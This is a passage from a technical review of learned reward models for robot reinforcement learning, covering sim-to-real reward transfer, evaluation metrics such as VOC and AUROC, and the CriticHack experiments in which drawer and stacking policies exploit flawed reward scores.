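
In simulated tests, the learning agent had a different colour or a thicker body than the expert. A version of XIPER without translation still trained reasonable policies when the colour differed, but did very badly when the body differed. The full version did better on most tasks. Translation quality mattered most on tasks that needed precision. A moderately worse translator did no harm on some tasks that tolerated more error, but with it, policies for balancing a pole on a cart failed completely.

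Yang and colleagues then gave XIPER simulated expert videos and used it to score recordings of a real arm reaching for a target. The translator removed cables and other hardware that the simulated arm lacks, and the learned rewards rose and fell with the true task rewards. This is a stronger check than the one on Rewarding DINO because it includes a measured reward. However, Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on the robot. Training would steer the policy towards any images that the translator gets wrong, and a translator trained to produce simulator-like images could make an unfamiliar failure look like a success in the simulator.

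GIFT, the method of Amin and colleagues, translates objects instead of pixels. A language model infers the intention behind the user's demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, by comparing them with other rollouts. In a new scene, it replaces each relevant object with the training object that played the same role, for example modelling clay with a paintbrush, and marks the rest as distractors. It leaves the robot's position unchanged. The old reward model can then score the scene.

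In simulation with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than methods based on visual or verbal similarity at predicting which of two rollouts a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and by 20% on two harder ones. The visual method had matched the paintbrush with a broomstick, and the verbal method with a toothbrush. However, GIFT needs a symbolic description of the scene, so a camera system must first identify the objects correctly.

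### When the reward model outlasts the policy

Translation may be unnecessary. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, trained a policy and a reward predictor together in one environment and then changed what the camera recorded. They froze the predictor and used its scores to train the policy further in the new environment, where no true reward was available. They reason that visual errors harm a policy more than they harm a reward predictor. A policy's errors build up over a rollout because a wrong action moves the robot into a state where the next action is also likely to be wrong, whereas a wrong score does not affect the next score in this way.

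Some errors in the scores are also harmless. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar backgrounds made the predicted rewards noisier and more conservative, roughly according to

predicted reward = k · true reward + b, with k > 0

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number k does not change which policy is best. Adding a constant b does not change it either if all rollouts last equally long, but that condition fails in the peg task, where success ends the rollout. If k is 0.5 and b is 0.1, seating the peg gives a reward of 0.6 once, while waiting for all 150 steps gives 0.1 per step, a discounted total of about 3.3 with γ = 0.97.

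Wang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with moving video backgrounds. With the harder backgrounds, the average return rose from 303 to 860 for balancing a pole and from 377 to 560 for walking, but fell from 171 to 154 for running. That drop is well within the variation between runs, but they suspect that the predictor's errors had become too large for it to be useful. In another benchmark, which also changed colours and camera angles, returns improved most at moderately high levels of distraction. Mild distraction had done little harm, so there was less to improve, and at the highest level the predictor itself became less accurate.

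They also trained a policy in simulation to move a gripper to a red disc, then continued its training on a real UR-5 arm with the frozen predictor. The success rate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the gain is about four or five extra successes and could be due to chance. The success criterion was also loose, since any position within 5 cm of the centre counted.

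A frozen predictor is therefore most promising when the change is moderate, the task tolerates small errors and the scores keep their order. For example, the untranslated version of XIPER worked with a new colour but not with a new body. Translation is more useful after a change of shape, if the translator is accurate enough for the task. Wang and colleagues assume that the two environments differ only in what the camera records, so their argument does not cover differences in physics, such as a block that moves in the simulator but jams on the real table.

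### Rewards that contain the simulator's physics

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains how a reward can come to depend on the physics of the environment in which it was learned. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Adding a potential-based shaping term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an expert behaves the same way with or without the term. The demonstrations therefore don't determine which reward is the true one, and the algorithm may return either.

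In the training environment this makes no difference. The trouble comes when the reward network takes only the current state s and the action a as input. To reproduce a shaping term, it must predict the next state. If the simulator always moves from s to T(s, a), the network can learn

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The learned reward now depends on the simulator's physics, T. If the same action has a different result on the real robot, the network still gives the reward for the simulated result.

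Suppose a robot has to push a block across a table. The potential Φ is the fraction of the distance covered, each simulated push moves the block a tenth of the way, and γ is 0.97. A push from 0.4 to 0.5 then earns a reward of 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.085. The network learns to assign a reward of about 0.085 to pushing from this position.

On the real table, the block jams at 0.4. The state and the action are the same as before, so each further push still earns 0.085, for a discounted total of about 2.8 over 150 steps. If the robot freed the block and pushed it to the goal, it would earn the task reward of 1 and less than 0.5 for the six remaining pushes, so the best policy under the learned reward is to keep pushing the jammed block. A reward computed from the real next state would be 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.012 for each push of the jammed block.

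Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem under certain conditions. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and chains of linked states must connect all states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some other state. If a learned state-only reward then produces the best policy in the training environment, it also does so under any other physics. Conversely, a learned reward that works under all physics must depend only on the state.

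Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a discriminator as adversarial imitation does, but builds this function into it:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h can absorb the shaping, and g is the reward carried over to a new environment. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g matches the true reward up to a constant.

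Fu and colleagues had an agent learn a reward in a maze where it had to pass a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that it had to pass on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led new policies to the goal. The state-action rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. In another test, they learned the reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward made the robot turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, for a score of 130. This was well below the 316 reached with the true reward, but the other methods they tested did not get the robot to move forwards at all.

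Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance. On HalfCheetah, when the environment did not change, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. A state-only reward cannot include HalfCheetah's penalty for large actions, although this may not explain the whole difference.

### Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning

A reward that depends only on states can still depend on the simulator's physics if it estimates future success. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each state when following that policy. A value function learned in simulation may rate a block near the table's edge highly because simulated blocks slide smoothly along the edge, even if real blocks catch there. With potential-based shaping, such errors don't change which policy is optimal, but a robot that learns from an hour of practice may not reach that policy.

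Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use a simulated value function V as the potential and deliberately accept some of its bias. The robot receives

r̄(s, s′) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the original reward, but it maximises only the next n rewards instead of all future ones. When these rewards are added up with discounting, most of the values cancel and the total is

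r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(sₙ₋₁) + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The last term does not depend on what the robot does, so the robot maximises the real rewards of the next n steps plus the simulator's estimate of the rewards after that. As n grows, the estimate loses its influence and the method approaches ordinary potential-based shaping. With a small n, the estimate has a lot of influence and favours behaviour that succeeded in simulation, but the robot only has to learn how to reach a slightly better state nearby, which takes far less real data than learning the whole task.

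With n = 1, the choice depends only on V(s₁), because r(s₀) is the same for every action. If outcomes are deterministic, only the order of the values matters. Three reachable states with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 lead to the same choice as they would with values of 2, 50 and 51. The simulator can therefore be wrong about how likely success is, provided that it ranks nearby states correctly. If outcomes are random, the robot compares average values, so the sizes of the values also matter.

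A correct choice among neighbouring states must also lead to the goal in the end. Yin and colleagues call V *improvable* if every real state offers some action for which

γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s) ≥ −r(s)

When the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.97 and the current state's value is 0.5, some action must lead to states with an average value of at least about 0.515. The real action may be quite different from the simulated one. In one example, a real pendulum has friction that the simulator leaves out. The motor can cancel the friction with extra torque, so the pendulum can still make every simulated movement and the value function V remains a good guide.

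The condition that V is improvable gives a much tighter bound on the loss of performance. Suppose V differs from the true optimal value by at most ε everywhere. An earlier bound is proportional to γⁿε/(1 − γⁿ), leaving aside errors in any learned model of the physics. If V is improvable and n is small enough, the bound is proportional to γⁿε. This removes the factor 1/(1 − γⁿ), which at γ = 0.97 is about 33 for n = 1 and about 9 for n = 4.

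The jammed block shows how the condition can fail. If the robot has to pull the block back to free it, every useful first move lowers V. A one-step policy gains nothing by pushing, but has no reason to pull back either. A policy with a longer horizon can accept a temporary drop in V. In the researchers' simulated tests, changing n hardly affected a walking task but made a large difference in a peg-insertion task.

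Yin and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator deliberately modeled the towel and the ball as rigid pucks, so its physics was wrong for those two tasks. Policies trained only in simulation did poorly on all five tasks. Fine-tuning with the method raised success to 100% at hammering and pushing within an hour, and to 70% at insertion within two hours. Several standard fine-tuning methods learned more slowly or failed, and some made the policy lose skills it had learned in simulation.

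One of the methods in these comparisons used the same shaped reward with the full horizon and also did worse. This suggests that the bias was worth accepting, but the horizon was not the only difference, because the short-horizon version also learned a model of the real physics and used it to generate more practice. The experiments largely avoided the perception gap because the system calculated object positions from markers or coloured points. Yin and colleagues name learning from raw images as an important next step.

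### Training on real hardware

Few experiments have trained a policy on a real robot with a reward model from simulation. Two studies from 2026 come close, but one uses the reward mostly for planning and the other adds real training data.

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, trained several networks in simulation. An encoder summarises the robot's sensor readings, a dynamics network predicts how this summary will change after a series of actions, and two other networks predict rewards and values. On the real robot, they froze everything except the dynamics network, which they trained on the robot's own rollouts. The robot then chose its actions by predicting the results of many possible action sequences and scoring them. Once the dynamics network has learned to predict that a foot will slip, the frozen reward and value networks score the slip instead of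 the firm step that the simulator would have predicted.

The tests included inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg using camera images, and walking a four-legged robot over slippery panels and soft foam. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the system typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative. When the researchers also let the encoder change, performance collapsed because the frozen reward and value networks received inputs unlike those they were trained on. Varied training data were also essential. In simulation, the full system inserted the peg in 90% of attempts, while a version trained on the same amount of expert data alone succeeded in 10%.

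In the walking experiments, two standard algorithms also trained policies on the real robot with the same frozen, transferred reward model, but the policies improved little or not at all. The reward model is unlikely to be the main cause, since the planner made good progress with it. Apparently, a useful reward is not enough when a standard algorithm has only minutes of real data. The planner is also limited, because it stops improving when the frozen value function can no longer distinguish good rollouts from better ones.

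In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) successfully trained policies on five laboratory tasks, such as loading a centrifuge tube and using a pipette. They built a photorealistic simulated copy of each scene. The simulator labelled events, such as a secure grasp, and measured progress between them. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels using simulated images, and used a small set of annotated real videos to teach it what the same events look like in reality. They then froze the model before training in the real environment. There, the robot earned credit for each event once, and for further progress only when it passed its previous best, so repeatedly pushing a jammed block would earn no further credit.

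Training with this reward, without any policy from simulation, led to an average success rate of 92%. HIL-ConRFT, the training method Sun and colleagues built on, reached 44% with a sparse reward. Also starting from a policy from simulation raised the rate from 92% to 98%, with at most 25 minutes of real interaction per task. These rates come from the last ten training episodes of each task, or 50 episodes per method, and the difference between 92% and 44% is too large to be chance in a sample of that size. An operator could correct the robot during training, so the results don't reflect the dense reward alone.

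The policy experiments do not show how much of the gain came from simulation, because they did not include a reward model trained only on the real annotations. In a direct test, the reward model recognised events almost perfectly, but all 50 real rollouts were successful, so the test could not measure the rate of false positives on failed attempts.

### Choosing a remedy

**Randomising the simulator** means varying its lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and masses until the real environment falls within the range. This needs no real data, and Levy and colleagues relied on it heavily for their camera images. It works only if the developer anticipates the relevant differences. It also does little for a reward that takes only the state and the action. If the simulated block jams in half of all pushes from 0.4, a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of 0.085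 and −0.012, and so gives about 0.04 for every push against a permanently stuck block.

**Translating images** suits cases where the reward model already works in simulation and the robot can safely collect random real images. Such images may not cover the precise movements that matter near the end of a task, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can test the translator on staged real failures, for instance by wedging the peg by hand and checking whether it still looks wedged in the translated image.

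**Adapting on real demonstrations** has the most direct support from hardware, in the laboratory tasks of Sun and colleagues. Robo-Dopamine's results also support it, since policies trained with that model succeed less often when it isn't adapted to the new task. Demonstrations give the reward model examples of real success, but it also needs a few annotated failures to learn what a real jam looks like.

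**State-only rewards** are the natural choice when the simulation and the real environment differ mainly in their physics. Many progress models already have this form, because they score images and receive no actions. But the images must show the outcome. If a wedged peg and a seated peg look the same in the wrist camera's images, the reward model needs another view or a force sensor to tell them apart.

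## Testing the reward model before a policy is trained on it

Training a policy on a real robot takes hours, so developers usually test the reward model first. The common test compares the model's scores with correct labels on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A good result is weaker evidence than it seems, because held-out data contain situations in the proportions in which they were recorded, whereas a policy in training moves towards whichever situations score highest.

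### Small average errors and bad policies

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a small error on the data guarantees a good policy. They measure the error of a learned reward R̂ against the true reward R as

error = E[|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|] / (max R − min R)

where the average runs over the states s and actions a in the data. An error of 0.01 means that the scores are off by 1% of the reward's range on average. The *regret* of a policy π measures how much true return it gives up:

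regret(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected discounted return under the true reward, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values any policy can reach. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

A reward model with low error can still produce a policy with high regret if it misscores one rare kind of state. Suppose that one training frame in 1,000 shows the peg pressed against the board beside the hole. The reward model gives these frames a 1 instead of a 0 and scores all other frames correctly, so its error is 0.001. A reward of 1 ends the rollout. Seating the peg takes 22 steps and earns a discounted reward of 0.97²² ≈ 0.51. Pressing it against the board needs no alignment and takes perhaps 15 steps, which earns 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63. The best policy under the learned reward therefore presses the peg against the board every time and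 never earns the task reward, so its regret is 1.

If one frame in ten showed the peg in this position, the same mistake would produce an error of 0.1, and the developer would notice it. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this point. When the data include every combination of state and action, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. Lukas Fluri's own summary, *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, gives the condition for keeping regret below a chosen limit L:

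error < (1 − γ)/√2 · (J_max − J_min)/(max R − min R) · p_min · L

Here p_min is the share of the data in the rarest combination. The product of 1 − γ and the ratio of the two ranges is at most 1, so the error must stay below about 0.71 · p_min · L. If the rarest combination makes up one in 100,000 data points and the regret must stay below L = 0.1, the error has to be less than a millionth of the reward's range. A better proof could relax this condition by a factor of √2 at most. With camera images as input, the rarest situations are far rarer than one in 100,000, and no realistic test set could confirm that the error is small enough.

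The negative results in Fluri's paper assume a fixed error ε. Suppose a bad policy visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. Then some reward model has an error of at most ε and still makes that policy optimal, because it can overrate only those pairs and be right everywhere else. In some problems, no dataset prevents this. If ε is 0.01 and 100 bad policies share no state-action pairs, at least one of them accounts for 1% of the data or less. In Fluri's language-model example, a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and most of these styles are rare in any training set.

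A penalty for moving away from the initial policy, such as the KL penalty, changes these results but does not reverse them. With full coverage and a small enough error, the trained policy is guaranteed to have lower regret than the initial one, unless the initial policy was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty together. For a fixed error, unsafe datasets still exist, but the overrated behaviour must be rarer in them than it would need to be without the penalty. Its score has to be high enough to outweigh the penalty, and a larger mistake keeps the average error low only if it affects fewer data points.

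These proofs allow a wrong score to be arbitrarily large, but many robot reward models output a number between 0 and 1, which limits the damage under a strong KL penalty. The penalty leads to rollouts being reweighted by exp(R/β), so with β = 0.25 no rollout can become more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. A behaviour that appears in one of 10,000 initial rollouts therefore stays below 0.6% of rollouts. With β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million times, which is too high to protect against such a behaviour.

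The analysis also concerns the worst case. It shows that a reward model with a small error can be misleading, but not how often training would produce such a model, and Fluri notes in a summary that neural networks usually do better than the worst case. In practice, an average error is informative only about behaviour that the test data cover well, so a developer needs to know which behaviour the policy will produce and how the reward model scores it.

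### Value-Order Correlation

Real robot videos rarely come with a true reward for each frame, so developers often use the order of the frames instead. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind, *Value-Order Correlation* (VOC), along with GVL. VOC is the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of an expert video and the order in which the frames occurred. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their sizes. It is 1 if every later frame scores higher and −1 if every later frame scores lower. Four frames with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.8, because the middle two are in the wrong order.

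The test needs no annotation and works for any robot, and a low score is a useful warning. Ma and colleagues used GVL to give more weight to the promising steps in demonstrations of seven real tasks, then compared the resulting policies with ordinary imitation. On the two tasks with the lowest VOC, opening a drawer (0.09) and removing gears (0.19), the weighting made the policy worse. On the other five, where VOC was at least 0.43, it improved the policy on four and made no difference on one. They ran only ten trials per task. The policies also imitated fixed demonstrations, so their training involved no exploration that could find frames GVL overrated.

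A high VOC is much less informative, because time and progress increase together in a successful video. When Ma and colleagues showed a vision-language model the frames in order, it gave steadily rising scores to nearly every video, including failures. VOC went up but no longer distinguished successes from failures, so GVL shuffles the frames. Ma and colleagues also note that VOC suits tasks with a single natural order of frames and is poorly suited to wiping or stirring.

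*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, annotated to show when the robot makes or loses progress. One control ignored the video and output the elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any real model's, but it scored zero at both ranking finished attempts and detecting lost progress.

Some real models come close to this pattern. The smaller RoboReward model had a VOC of 0.81 but detected only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress. Robometer had a VOC of 0.83 and detected 26% of them, but only 18% of the drops in its score matched a real loss of progress. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf and undoes all its work. The survey plots nine models' scores for this video. Five models lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than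 before.

Overall accuracy at judging the direction of change is also misleading, because nine out of ten annotated changes were gains. Always predicting "rising" scored better than half of the specialised single-camera models on a measure that weights gains and losses equally. Developers should therefore separately report how well their models detect losses.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether a reward model's scores depend on elapsed time. The test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards without a break. A good model's scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and *Cycle-VOC* averages the rank correlations with these two expected trends. The larger version of TOPReward, which uses the probability that a vision-language model would call the task complete, had a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. Robometer had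 a VOC of 0.86 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.89, although its training included rewound videos, which makes this test easier for it.

Robometer did worse when Liu and colleagues kept the video and changed the instruction. They wrote four altered versions, changing the object, the action, the placement or another requirement, and checked whether the original instruction still produced the largest rise in score. It did in 29% of videos, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five instructions. When only the object differed, the original instruction produced the larger rise 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

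A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the test should match how training will use the score. Liang, Lin and colleagues found about twice the usual share of complete successes among the 10% of attempts with the highest final RoboReward scores. RoboReward is therefore useful for selecting good recordings, even though it misses nearly all losses within them. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes and separately tests whether scores drop and recover around a retry.

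The test should also use the same reward model output that the policy will be trained on. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a network trained on progress labels and preferences picked the successful attempt in 98.3% of held-out pairs from four tasks. Reinforcement learning on those tasks used the network's progress scores rather than its preferences, and reached a mean evaluation score of 19.4%. A version trained on relations between levels of progress instead of preferences reached 36.7%.

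### The drawer and stacking experiments

A reward model that does well on a benchmark with videos from many policies and tasks may still be unusually bad at judging the mistakes that a developer's own policy makes on a single task. On the benchmark of Liang, Lin and colleagues, for example, Robometer was among the models least likely to give a high final score to attempts that had no effect or used the wrong object. But in Luo and colleagues' CriticHack experiments, Robometer rewarded mistakes of this kind.

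Luo and colleagues trained simulated policies on frozen reward models and used the simulator to record what the robot did. In the drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the task fails and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the rollout counts as a *wrong-object failure*. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure means it put a decoy cube there instead. The labels come from joint positions and contacts between objects, which the reward model never receives.

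The policies were diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements over several steps. Each training run adjusted all of the policy's roughly 250 million denoising parameters over 5,040 rollouts. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight camera frames. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the true result, using the same starting point, algorithm and number of rollouts. In the drawer task, the true result was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

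Every drawer policy was tested on the same 512 starting conditions. Over five runs with Robometer as the reward, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, and both rates rose in every run. Over five runs with true completion as the reward, success rose by an average of 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, a rise small enough to be chance. After three more runs with each reward, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher under Robometer than under true completion, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 11.6.

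The result held across reward models and starting policies. Training on RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Training on the reward recipe published with Robometer, which sums progress scores until the success probability exceeds 0.6, raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. Training a second starting policy with Robometer on a different drawer layout raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. In these last runs, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Training thus replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

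The policies kept this habit on a real arm. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka robot without further training. They mixed the policies in random order within each round and ran 120 trials per condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
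| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Each of the three Robometer policies did so 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for each of the three trained on true completion. The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% in the robot trials could be due to chance.

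A developer who watched only the success rate would have approved of the drawer training in simulation. They would also have approved of Robometer before training, because it separated successes from failures well.

### An average that hides the important failures

The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the 512 rollouts of the first starting policy, but 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

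The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure:

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · A(other)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, and the formula gives

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise, so they dominate the average. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the experiments from the second starting policy. Across rollouts from before and during training, the AUROC was 0.813 against all failures but 0.372 against wrong-object failures, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts had opened the wrong drawer.

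Luo and colleagues traced the fault by rescoring stored drawer videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer's scores do depend on the type of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60. The scores reflect whether a drawer is opened but depend little on which drawer the instruction names.

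### The reweighting rule

Separating the kinds of failure exposes a weakness, but it does not settle what training will do. Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, so one might expect training to favour success and reduce the failures. The reweighting formula for the KL penalty explains why both increased. Summed over all rollouts with the same outcome c, it becomes

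p_β(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's initial probability, M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with that outcome, r is the learned reward, and M is the same average over all initial rollouts. An outcome becomes more frequent if M_c is larger than M. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, this reduces to a comparison of average scores:

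rate of change of log p_β(c) as 1/β increases from 0 = mean score of c − mean score of all rollouts

In the drawer task, the mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. Successes and wrong-object failures scored 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall mean, so both should grow at nearly the same relative rate. The overall mean implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures, which is 0.14 below it, so these should become rarer.

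If every rollout receives the mean score for its outcome, the formula with β = 1 raises success from 17.2% to 23.1% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 18.4%, and lowers other failures from 68.8% to 58.5%. Wrong-object failures increase even though they score lower than successes, because most of the rollouts they replace score much lower still.

Luo and colleagues made a closer comparison by reweighting the 512 individual rollouts, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while eight training runs produced average increases of 10.0 and 10.2. For the second starting policy, it predicted increases of 4.1 and 3.9 points, and training produced 8.4 and 3.8. Exact agreement would be surprising, because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting only changes how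 often the initial policy's existing behaviour occurs.

Stronger optimisation can make the outcome worse. When β is small, exp(r/β) is so much larger for the highest scores that they determine the result and the averages matter little. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, training left the policy's network unchanged and only learned which of 24 fixed noise patterns to give it. One training algorithm came to select mainly the patterns with the highest scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This is the more familiar form of reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the success rate falls.

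In the stacking task, the mean score of wrong stacks should be compared with that of correct stacks rather than that of all rollouts. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes. If training makes the policy choose the cube in the second position more often, it chooses the one in the first less often, so a wrong stack mainly replaces a correct one.

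Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position. Luo and colleagues recorded predictions for three arrangements of the cubes before training. In the first arrangement, the target was in the first position and a nearly red decoy was in the second. Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training on it would produce more wrong stacks. Three training runs on Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success reduced it to zero.

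The second arrangement swapped the two cubes. Correct stacks now averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, and training on Robometer eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. The same reward model, with the same flaw, was thus harmful or useful depending on the cubes' positions. The prediction also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Wrong stacks averaged more than the 0.34 for all rollouts, so the rule for the drawer task would have predicted more of them.

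The third arrangement returned the target to the first position, but the decoy was nearly red in some training rollouts and blue in others. Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Applied to each colour separately, the rule predicted that correct stacks would become less common relative to wrong ones when the decoy was nearly red. But the policy chose the same position for both colours, and the scores averaged over the colours favoured the target. Wrong stacks disappeared with both decoys, as Luo and colleagues had predicted, and success rose to 84%.

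### A check before training and a repair

The rule needs only rollouts of the initial policy, so a developer can apply it before any reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues give four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they would replace. In the drawer task these are all rollouts, and in the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

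The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In simulation, the labels come from the positions of the objects. On a real robot, a person can label a few hundred videos by hand. Luo and colleagues scored the 120 videos of the initial policy on the Franka arm and found a mean score of 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The check therefore detects the problem on real images too, although they ran it there on policies whose results they already had.

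Some obvious responses to an alarm did not work. Stopping training earlier reduced the harm but also the gain, because wrong-object failures were already increasing by the first checkpoint. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made matters worse, because the difference ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes. Training a separate success classifier on outcomes labelled by the simulator did work. When training started from the second policy, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it needed 384 labelled rollouts of this task.

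Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated rollout, they restore the scene at each of the eight camera frames and move every object not named in the instruction back to its initial position, leaving the arm and the named object where they were. They then render the images again, and Robometer scores the edited frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but pulled out the upper one, the edited frames show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so the rollout looks like a failure.

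In the drawer task, the repair lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but lowered the mean score of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall mean of 0.27, so the check predicted that they would not increase. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong stacks remained. On the Franka arm, the policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. Luo and colleagues ran these trials after the others instead of mixing them in, so a change in the setup could have affected the results.

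Two controls support their explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving any objects did not help, and the three stacking runs with this reward ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks out of 128. Setting the reward to zero whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm failed for a different reason. The robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer rollouts, so this rule gave nearly every success zero reward. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 after training.

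The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. Such a simulator can often also compute whether the task was completed, and training on true completion worked equally well in these tasks. The repair is therefore most useful where the simulator tracks the objects but success is hard to define in code. It also erases evidence of side effects. A robot that knocks over a cup while opening the middle drawer gets the same score as one that leaves the cup standing. If the robot must first move an unnamed obstacle, the edited frames could show an impossible scene.

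The check gave the right answer in all nine studies to which Luo and colleagues applied it. The comparison score below is the mean over all rollouts for the drawer tasks and over correct stacks for the stacking tasks:

| Task | Reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes* | 14% → 25% |
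| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
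| Stacking, target first, two decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first | Repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

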